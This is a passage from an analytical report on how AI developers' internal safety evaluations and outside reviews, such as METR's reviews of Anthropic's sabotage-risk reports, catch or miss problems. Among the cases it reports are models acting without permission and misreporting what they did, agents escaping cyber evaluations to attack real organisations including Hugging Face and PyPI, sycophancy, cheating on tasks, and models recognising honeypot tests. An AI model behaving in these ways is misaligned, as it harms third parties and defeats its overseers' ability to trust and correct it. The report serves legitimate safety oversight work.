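Accounting has detailed rules, and listed companies must have an external auditor who examines the same accounts as the internal one. An internal auditor who objects to a figure can therefore cite a rule and expect an outsider to look at the figure too. An evaluator at an AI developer who doubts that forty practice networks can represent the world's waterworks has no settled standard to cite, and may have no regulator to call. Direct access to the board might matter more to an evaluator with nowhere else to turn, but it might also achieve less, because board members would have to choose between two experts without an agreed way to tell which is right.

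## What case reports from AI developers show

When evaluators at an AI developer have doubts about a model, the outcome depends largely on the people in charge. Several such cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have become public since 2024. They are the most direct evidence of how these companies treat safety staff and their warnings, but in most cases the information comes mainly or only from the company itself.

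### Why the public cases are a poor sample

The cases from Boeing and JPMorgan became public because they ended badly. AI developers also publicise their successes, since holding back a model makes a company look careful. Ignored warnings usually become public only through leaks, lawsuits or accidents, and most ordinary decisions probably never do.

This can make a careless company look better than a careful one. Suppose evaluators at each of two developers raise 100 serious warnings. The first developer acts on 20 and announces 10 of those, and 4 of the 80 it ignored leak. The second acts on 80 but announces only 4 of those, and its staff leak 10 of the 20 it ignored. The public hears of 14 warnings from each company, of which the first acted on 71% and the second on 29%.

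False alarms are also hard to spot. If a company cancels a release because of a mistaken warning, nobody outside can use the model and find out that it was safe, so the cancellation looks like a success for the evaluators.

There are few public examples of restraint by AI developers. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (August 2026) said that OpenAI might be the first leading developer known to have slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability. Earlier models may not have justified a delay, or companies may have delayed some of them without saying so.

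### GPT-6.1 Astra and the August slowdown

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, in October 2026, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the company had scrapped the release. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, researchers had raised concerns during internal testing because the model carried on with tasks without asking the user's permission, tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done.

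Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed the main points in the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. She said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Public accounts attribute the decision to scrap the release to OpenAI as a whole, but under the company's 2025 framework, the chief executive or a delegate would have been responsible for it.

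Jain also told the *Journal* that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the report did not say which ones. This makes it hard to judge how bad the results were. OpenAI wrote one safety test after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. If this was one of the two evaluations, GPT-6.1 could not have improved on its predecessor's perfect score, and "worse" could mean anything from a single failure to hundreds.

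The evaluators seem to have had an unusually receptive audience. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed a call to slow the development of advanced AI. A week before the decision became public, the company had said it would pause training its top models on tasks involving external tools. A warning from the builders might have been enough then.

A product manager might also have held the model back for commercial reasons, because customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work. A case in which customers loved a model that endangered other people would be a better test of the evaluators' influence.

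Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected some people to dismiss OpenAI's announcement that it was scrapping the model as a way to attract investors and publicity. He thought the company deserved some credit, because it lost a launch just before its annual developer conference, some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and investors seemed to be reacting badly to safety concerns. But he found it worrying that the decision was OpenAI's, since the public has to rely on the goodwill of companies with strong reasons to release their models. Internal evaluators similarly rely on the goodwill of executives if their findings affect decisions only when executives agree.

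OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI promoted the new model as more efficient and better at complex professional projects. Results for both models on the two evaluations would help outsiders judge whether the extra weeks fixed the problem.

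OpenAI had already slowed the release of the original Astra model in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI had expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, because after its own evaluations it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability. This is a fairly clear case of a developer acting on its internal evaluations, though the account again comes from OpenAI.

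OpenAI's pauses in training that summer are weaker evidence. OpenAI says that after the Hugging Face attack it stopped some training for two weeks to strengthen its security, and held back a large training run until 28 August. An attack on a real company prompted these pauses, and executives could hardly have ignored it even without an evaluation team.

### Claude Opus 4 and Meta's Muse

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a rule written in advance can lead a developer to act on an uncertain finding. The company had tested whether the model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It said it had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need its stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. But it could not rule this out, as it had for earlier models, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. They included stronger protection against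 theft of the model and more effort to block requests for help with such weapons.

Anthropic's policy gave this decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company released the model with the new safeguards, so it could act on the finding without cancelling the launch. Executives probably find it easier to accept bad news when they have a workable response ready.

The burden of proof mattered more here than who managed the testers. Under the same rule, evaluators at Heron's developer would not have needed to prove that the model could attack a real waterworks. Two successful break-ins out of forty should have been enough to stop the company from ruling out such an attack. Separating the testers from the builders could still have helped if Anthropic's builders had been too ready to rule out a danger, but the Opus 4 case doesn't show whether they would have been.

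Much less is known about Meta's case. In September 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a model in its Muse family over safety and security concerns. He was implying at the time that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and an example of a company restraining itself supported his position. The delay may well have happened as he described, but outsiders cannot learn anything from it about internal evaluators without knowing who raised the concerns, whether anyone resisted, and what Meta changed before release.

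### The GPT-4o update and the testers' doubts

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In its account of the mistake, published in early May, OpenAI said that its standard evaluations had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had liked it, but that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

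More independent testers might not have stopped the release, because these testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. A team with the power to delay the launch would have had to act on a hunch. A team that regularly delayed launches on hunches would probably catch some bad updates and hold up many good ones.

A better test could have solved the problem without changing who reported to whom. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk. A bad score on such an evaluation would have given the builders themselves a clear reason to delay the release.

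In response, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and consider blocking a launch based on a tester's impression of a model's behaviour, even when user ratings were good. The second change could give testers more influence, though neither change makes them more separate from the people who build the models.

Unusually, OpenAI itself described the ignored warning, after users had noticed the problem and complained. If the harm had been less obvious, the public would probably never have heard about the testers' doubts.

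### When the tests themselves cause harm

Evaluators can also cause the kind of harm they are testing for. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one used only internally. Configuration mistakes in the evaluations had let the models reach systems outside the test. The earliest incidents occurred in April.

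The Anadolu Agency reported that Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package ran on 15 systems. A month after the disclosure, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The accident could just as easily have happened to a team with its own budget and direct access to the board. Independence may make this kind of accident more likely if it means nobody outside the team inspects its equipment. Good elicitation adds to the danger because it gives a model strong tools and few safeguards. If someone had accidentally connected one of Heron's practice networks to a real waterworks, the evaluators could have cut off a town's water during a test of whether Heron could do so.

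A check by network engineers, or by internal auditors with the right technical skills, might have caught the mistakes. These reviewers would need to be independent of the evaluators, whereas most proposals focus on making evaluators independent of the builders.

Harm from testing also led California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), his office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its AI agents at least 80 times during testing. The office alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

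OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said that every major AI laboratory had found the same problem. No court has tested the allegations. A trial could make public internal documents that neither the company nor its critics had selected.

### The end of the Superalignment team

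Some of the best-known cases concern safety staff. OpenAI's Superalignment team studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Because it was a research group, its history provides little evidence of how well OpenAI tested its models, but it shows how much a safety team depends on managers for resources.

OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI closed the team. In Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Leike says that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the team more deeply across its research.

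Both descriptions could be accurate. Spreading safety researchers among other teams can make their knowledge more available to the people who build models, but it also removes a group whose leader could argue with management on its behalf. The case shows most clearly that a public promise of resources did not give the team control over them.

Later that month, OpenAI set up a committee to review its safety processes over 90 days and report to the full board. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Altman was on the committee, so he would help review safeguards he was responsible for as chief executive.

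Pay also affected who could speak publicly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company. An evaluator facing a similar choice might lose a great deal of money by publishing a concern.

A month before the team closed, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner has since said that the leak allegation was a pretext and that the company fired him because he had taken security concerns to the board. Three more dismissals in 2026 led to a similar dispute.

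### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The year before, they had helped write a paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to read a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem, which can reveal that the model is misbehaving. In the summer of 2026, the three raised concerns inside OpenAI about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to monitor.

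Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He had argued that METR needed more access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, republished by the *Hindustan Times* as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what happened next. On 1 September, the news site *The Information* published a story about Astra's design, and within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with its investigation.

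OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to *The Information*.

The table compares the two sides' accounts. It also draws on the researchers' posts in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) and the company's statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (Financial Express).

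| Point in dispute | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Korbak believes it was his concern about losing the ability to monitor AI. Balesni believes the three had put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. | The three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Raising safety concerns had nothing to do with it. |
| Confidential information | All three deny ever sharing it with anyone outside the company. | They mishandled sensitive information, and the breach of trust went beyond what their public letter describes. |
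| Signal | Balesni and Korbak say managers cited their disappearing messages. Korbak calls these a basic security practice. | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason. |
| Contact with outsiders | Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first. | The company supports work with outside safety organisations, and many of its researchers do it. |
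| Wang's access to an executive's email | She says she had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. | The company had no problem with the access itself. |
| Explanation given | They received nothing in writing about what they had mishandled. Korbak says he got no details. | The company generally keeps individual employment matters private. |

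An employee can raise a serious safety concern and also break a rule on confidential information, so parts of both accounts could be true. It would help to settle the matter if we knew what information OpenAI thinks they mishandled, who received it, and whether the company has dismissed other people for similar conduct when they had not criticised it, but none of this is public.

thezvi, who is sympathetic to the researchers, says that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed them, largely because of the company's record. That is a reason for suspicion but not evidence about these three people. He also accepts that OpenAI may have legal, ethical and practical reasons to say so little. Unfortunately, a company with a weak case would have reasons to stay silent too.

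The dismissals could affect future safety assessments whichever account is right. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations, while OpenAI says it encourages such discussions. No published survey shows how common this fear is. Staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't easily tell which conversations are safe, so an evaluator might leave an awkward finding out of an email to an outside colleague.

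In a letter to OpenAI's board and several of its safety bodies, the researchers asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their worry that employees are "unclear on where they stand". With such rules, researchers would know what they could share, and OpenAI could more easily show that someone had broken them.

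The letter also urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon its plans for outside assessors. The company said it was still committed to the plans, and in November it announced agreements with four outside evaluators. It is unclear whether its employees will speak openly to those evaluators.

Separation matters more directly here than in the release decisions, because a competent tester with no protection from dismissal may not stay long enough to have any effect. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. The leaders of the evaluation work report to that same executive. It is not public who made the final decision to dismiss the three.

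The rules for internal auditors would not have protected the dismissed employees, because those rules give the board a say only in dismissing the head of audit. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff from retaliation for reporting a danger, but the two sides disagree about why the employees were dismissed. An independent reviewer with access to the confidential evidence could judge whether OpenAI's reasons were sound without making that evidence public.

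One of the most common proposals for protecting people in this position is to give them access to the board. Balesni had already discussed his proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible with a board member and a senior executive, but he still lost his job. Outsiders don't know OpenAI's full reasons, so they can't say whether better access would have made a difference.

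## What outsiders found when they re-examined internal assessments

An outsider with enough access can check whether a developer's safety assessment is sound. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 and published its objections. These reviews are probably the best public evidence of what a developer's own assessment can miss, although they can't reveal problems that METR also missed.

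### Two reviews of one report

The closest thing to a paired comparison of inside and outside reviewers comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025). The report assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work on its own initiative and so contribute to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR both reviewed drafts of the report.

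The report considers nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the data that Anthropic uses to train its successors. Its argument relies heavily on three claims about Opus 4:

- It makes too many mistakes to carry out long, complex tasks reliably.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

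The internal team and METR both accepted the overall conclusion of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, though the internal team disputed some of the framing. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, written by one of the report's authors, says that the internal team had access to all the same information, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low for all nine routes, but only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals.

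This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting work in August, so it might have reached different findings alone. Both teams also relied mainly on tests that Anthropic had run, so they could easily have missed the same problems.

### What METR's questions brought to light

One discovery traced to METR concerns Opus 4's chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing down a harmful plan, the model may learn to carry out the plan without writing it down. Its chain of thought would then look reassuring whether or not the model was safe.

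METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its review would depend on and asked the company to confirm or reject each one. One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for what it wrote in its notes. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the notes. When METR asked for details, the company looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

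In the full report, Anthropic (2025) acknowledges "internal miscommunications" about this, which became clear only in response to METR's questions. So the internal review had evidently not resolved them, even though the internal team had at least as much access as METR.

METR's independence may deserve credit. An employee may trust colleagues' account of how they trained a model, while an outsider has more reason to ask for proof. But METR also used a good checklist, similar to the one it had used to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5, and an internal team could adopt the same checklist without changing who it reports to. For Heron, a checklist might require the evaluators to confirm that the model had enough time on each network, which would have exposed the one-hour limit.

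METR had only limited means of checking Anthropic's answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. METR was able to interview only one person, who contradicted nothing important. One interview is a small sample, and volunteers may be unusually happy with their employer. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power that had gone into each model, adjusted for better methods.

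The table sets out four of METR's points and how Anthropic dealt with them.

| METR's point | What Anthropic did or argued |
|---|---|
| Training may have taught Opus 4 to leave harmful plans out of its notes | Revised the report and moved away from this kind of training in newer models |
| Opus 4 might recognise a test without writing that down, so its good behaviour in tests may prove less | Argued that Opus 4 was too unreliable to hide bad behaviour across hundreds of test scenarios |
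| Anthropic's blind audits used faults that were easy to find, so they say little about subtle ones | Treated the audits as initial evidence that its methods work, but accepted that realistic faults are hard to create |
| Redactions hid evidence about how far Opus 4 had advanced on earlier models | Added a statement that it had shared an estimate with METR |

Anthropic and METR disagreed over the tests because they differed on how hard it is for a model to hide something. Anthropic reasoned that a model not capable of complex deception would eventually give itself away. METR replied that recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a bad goal, might not be complex. A model could do either by habit, much as a person can avoid an awkward subject without planning to.

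Anthropic reported that in about 5% of the conversations produced by its automated auditor, Opus 4 wrote something that clearly showed it suspected a test, and that it did not behave much differently in those conversations. But METR was worried about cases in which the model noticed a test and wrote nothing, which this count can't include. METR still thought serious sabotage unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

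METR originally found more problems in the internal assessment than its published list of objections shows. An earlier version of its review contained 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version has 3 significant and 9 minor. Some of the final issues were new, so METR must have dropped at least 11 of the original 23. It says the published report addressed many of them.

Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews, though they did not endorse every concern. They say that drafting the report and working with the two teams led them to substantially revise their account of the threats and supported changes in how Anthropic trains its models. That is good evidence that they used the criticism, but accepting it was relatively easy because no release depended on the report. Opus 4 had been on sale since May, and Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a report.

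### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic repeated the exercise with a newer model in February 2026. This time METR published two reviews, one of the original report and one of the version Anthropic revised after reading METR's comments. METR (2026) recommends the first review to readers because it covers the report as originally received. Publishing both partly solved a problem with the pilot, where readers could not see issues that had been removed before the final version.

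In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR had again seen a draft of the internal team's review, so its agreement with insiders deserves the same caution as before. But it had two major objections to the evidence.

The first concerned evaluation awareness, which METR had already raised about Opus 4. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 in simulated scenarios, including "honeypots", which tempt a model to misbehave when that seems safe. METR expected the model to recognise that many of these were artificial. Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or how it changed the model's behaviour, so the good results were hard to interpret. METR said it was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company.

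METR also found bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR saw Opus 4.6 cheat in 19 runs, compared with 5 for the previous model. The comparison is rough because METR used different equipment and ways of detecting cheating for the two models. None of the behaviour was severe, but METR reasoned that an assessment that missed these cases might have missed others.

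The second objection was that the report gave little reason to believe the model's abilities were limited. It relied mainly on a survey in which, according to the report, none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that, according to the model's system card, three of the 16 had at first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

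The five may have misunderstood the question and corrected themselves, or they may have felt pressure to give the answer their employer preferred. METR could not tell which without a better description of the follow-up. Either way, a reader who saw only "0 of 16" would not know that almost a third of the group had first answered differently. This is a failure of faithful reporting, but a mild one because Anthropic had published the full story elsewhere.

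A careful outsider could have made some of METR's findings from published documents, but others required access to the model or private information. The table separates the two groups.

| What METR found | What it needed |
|---|---|
| The "0 of 16" result left out five people's first answers | The published system card |
| The report had dropped an assumption about how widely other AI developers use Claude | Anthropic's previous report |
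| Opus 4.6 appeared to cheat more than its predecessor | Its own tests of both models |
| Training had changed too much for the previous model's good behaviour to offer much reassurance | Private information from Anthropic, along with METR's own tests |
| An experiment on how well the model could complete secret tasks had faults in its method | Anthropic's private admission |

The last of these made METR slightly less worried about the model, because its true score was probably lower than Anthropic had reported. But it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in the report's other experiments.

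METR also withdrew several objections after Anthropic gave it private information. In one case, Anthropic confirmed that the model had performed poorly in a test whose score the company had left out. An outsider with little access can therefore raise false alarms as well as miss hazards.

METR agreed with the internal assessment that the risk was low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic had planned to publish the report shortly after the model's launch. Someone approving a model before release has no evidence from public use, so METR's agreement does not show that the internal assessment would have been a sound basis for releasing Opus 4.6.

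### When METR rejected the argument

METR was harsher about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. One section of the report considers whether Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR says it does not think the report adequately supports its conclusion.

A staff survey was again part of the problem. METR objected to its small number of respondents, its framing and its coarse questions. It also cited its own earlier research, which had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. In METR's view, the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

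An argument can fail even if its conclusion is true. Even if Heron had been harmless, its forty practice networks would have been a poor reason to believe so. A company that often reaches the right answer for bad reasons will eventually release something dangerous. Outsiders who report only whether they agree with the conclusion would miss this problem, so it is useful that METR rates the reasoning separately.

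METR reviewed two sections of the next risk report, from August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. But Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026).

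With those data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This kind of disagreement can matter more than one about overall risk, because the rules attached to a threshold take effect too late if staff are slow to conclude that a model has crossed it.

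Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. After reading her colleagues' later findings and Anthropic's policy, she thought it looked as if AI had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, has promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

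### Tests by a rival and the attack on Hugging Face

Competitors can also check one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers.

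A rival developer uses its own tests, which should reduce shared blind spots, but it also applies its own views about good behaviour. A model that refuses most questions it is unsure about looks careful to one company and unhelpful to another. The exchange compared models rather than the internal teams that had assessed them, so it gives no estimate of what those teams missed. Each company also knew that the other would publish results about its models, which could have encouraged both to be polite.

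The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised the question of how well a developer knew what its models were doing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own AI agents, which it had been putting through a hacking evaluation, had probably carried it out.

In August, OpenAI and METR published separate reports that both concluded OpenAI's agents were responsible. METR also reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that their actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test scored them, not at stealing the answers. The two reports' agreement makes the basic facts more credible, but METR depended on OpenAI for access to what had happened inside the company. More generally, outside reviewers have found gaps in developers' internal monitoring of their models.

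### Assessors with more access

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the terms of an outside review can vary. The table covers five pieces of work, including a test METR (2026) ran in September on a model before its release.

| METR's work | Access and time | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers and one interview, over about ten weeks | Reviewed the text before publication and changed nothing |
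| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, early 2026 | Unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions, over three weeks | Could veto publication; METR reworded one minor issue to protect private information |
| Opus 5.5 before release, September 2026 | Use of the model for ten business days | Could review and edit; METR approved the final wording |
| Misalignment section of the August report, October 2026 | The internal report only | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
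| Speed of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Scores of unreleased models, other internal data and staff interviews, over 11 weeks | Could redact private information, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

An unused veto can still affect a review, because reviewers who know about it may soften their criticism to avoid a dispute. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of Anthropic's checks on the pilot review, and that it wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions. The harsh verdict on the February risk report suggests that Anthropic's influence over METR was not strong enough to prevent serious criticism.

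Money seems to be less of a problem. METR tested Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement and, according to the pilot report, had no financial relationship with Anthropic. But METR needs access to Anthropic's models and data to do its work, and only Anthropic can grant it, so Tirole's warning about favours that involve no money applies here too.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and with the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

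These evaluators are not equally independent. Gomez and colleagues warned that an outside audit firm may hope to sell the company other services, which is a more obvious concern with a consulting firm than with a nonprofit.

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from people at security companies, several of whom welcomed the arrangement. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought a team of six was far too small. He argued that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice, while six people at an AI developer would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He said that in his experience two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the areas they reach, but that nobody should assume the remaining areas are safe.

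The FAA's office for Boeing faced a similar mismatch in numbers. More access can worsen the mismatch, since every extra document takes time to read. A small team could still be useful if it chose a few important claims and checked them thoroughly, as METR did with its checklist. It would need to state clearly in its report which claims it had not checked.

### Evidence that the public can't see

METR's largest study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used deep access to examine how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index of test scores. The plausible range was 1.5 to 2.8 times. METR attributed most of the extra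 speed to AI.

Some of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released, so nobody could have collected it without internal access. thezvi says that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. If he is right, access changed the assessors' minds, which is a good sign that they learned something new from it.

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The agreement is only partly independent, because METR used the company's data. The index was Anthropic's own version of a public one, so a mistake in how staff calculated it could have misled both insiders and outsiders. METR also drew on interviews and informal polls. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR had criticised Anthropic a few months earlier for relying on a staff survey, and self-reported productivity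 is open to similar doubts. The test scores don't rely on self-reports, and they point in the same direction.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. thezvi especially regretted the redaction of METR's analysis of what might slow progress, because those obstacles affect how soon AI could improve itself with little human help.

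The earlier reviews sacrificed much less transparency. METR thought the redactions in the pilot report were justified. Anthropic removed five passages from the Opus 4.6 report, and METR said their contents had little influence on its conclusions. The November assessment used far more sensitive information, so the public has to take more of it on trust.

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help people who want to misuse its models, and some is commercially sensitive. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that redacting so much "makes it harder for others to check METR's work". But he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worried METR.

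Both reasons could be true and still be convenient for Anthropic. The details a competitor could learn from are the same ones that would let the public judge whether Anthropic is moving too fast, and Anthropic decides which to remove. METR's right to disclose redactions helps. METR could say that Anthropic had removed evidence, explain whether a conclusion depended on it, and list important evidence that it was and was not able to discuss. Readers can't check the removed evidence, but they know roughly where it would have been.

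A second outside team could help more. If it saw the same unredacted evidence as METR and reached its conclusions separately, the public would not have to rely on one group's judgement. It would need to work without seeing METR's draft, or it would repeat the weakness of the paired reviews.

### The outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements are with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their users or developers, and Goodfire studies models' internal workings. Because the four use different methods, they should be less likely to share blind spots than four groups that all ran the same kind of test.

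OpenAI's offer of access seems narrower than Anthropic's, since OpenAI promised some of the internal resources its own researchers use, while Anthropic described METR's access as employee-like. These descriptions are too vague to establish which company is more open. An outside evaluator with employee-like access may still lack an essential log file that a narrower agreement might include. Evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them, who may be harder to find at OpenAI after it dismissed METR's main technical contact.

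Transluce's task, a review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, bears most directly on whether internal teams produce reliable assessments. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. METR's reviews of Anthropic started from a finished report, whose writers had already chosen what to include. A review that starts from the tests could catch earlier mistakes, such as a badly scored run or a scenario that every model recognises as fake.

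If Transluce's review only covers OpenAI's results, Transluce can judge the reasoning but may repeat errors in the data. If it also runs its own tests on the same version of a model before seeing what OpenAI's staff found, it could produce the first clean comparison of an internal team and an outside one. Both teams would then need to publish the hazards they missed as well as those they caught, because outsiders also overlook some.

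## Why weak measurement limits what can be concluded

Outsiders cannot work out what share of problems an AI developer's evaluation team misses, because developers do not publish full lists of what their teams found and nobody has a list of what the teams missed. Researchers have instead measured more visible things, such as how much detail developers publish, how experts grade their policies and what experts think developers should do. A company could score well on any of these and still produce poor safety assessments.

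### Scores for disclosure

The largest count concerns the social effects of AI models, such as bias, privacy and energy use. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. On each of seven topics, a report scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

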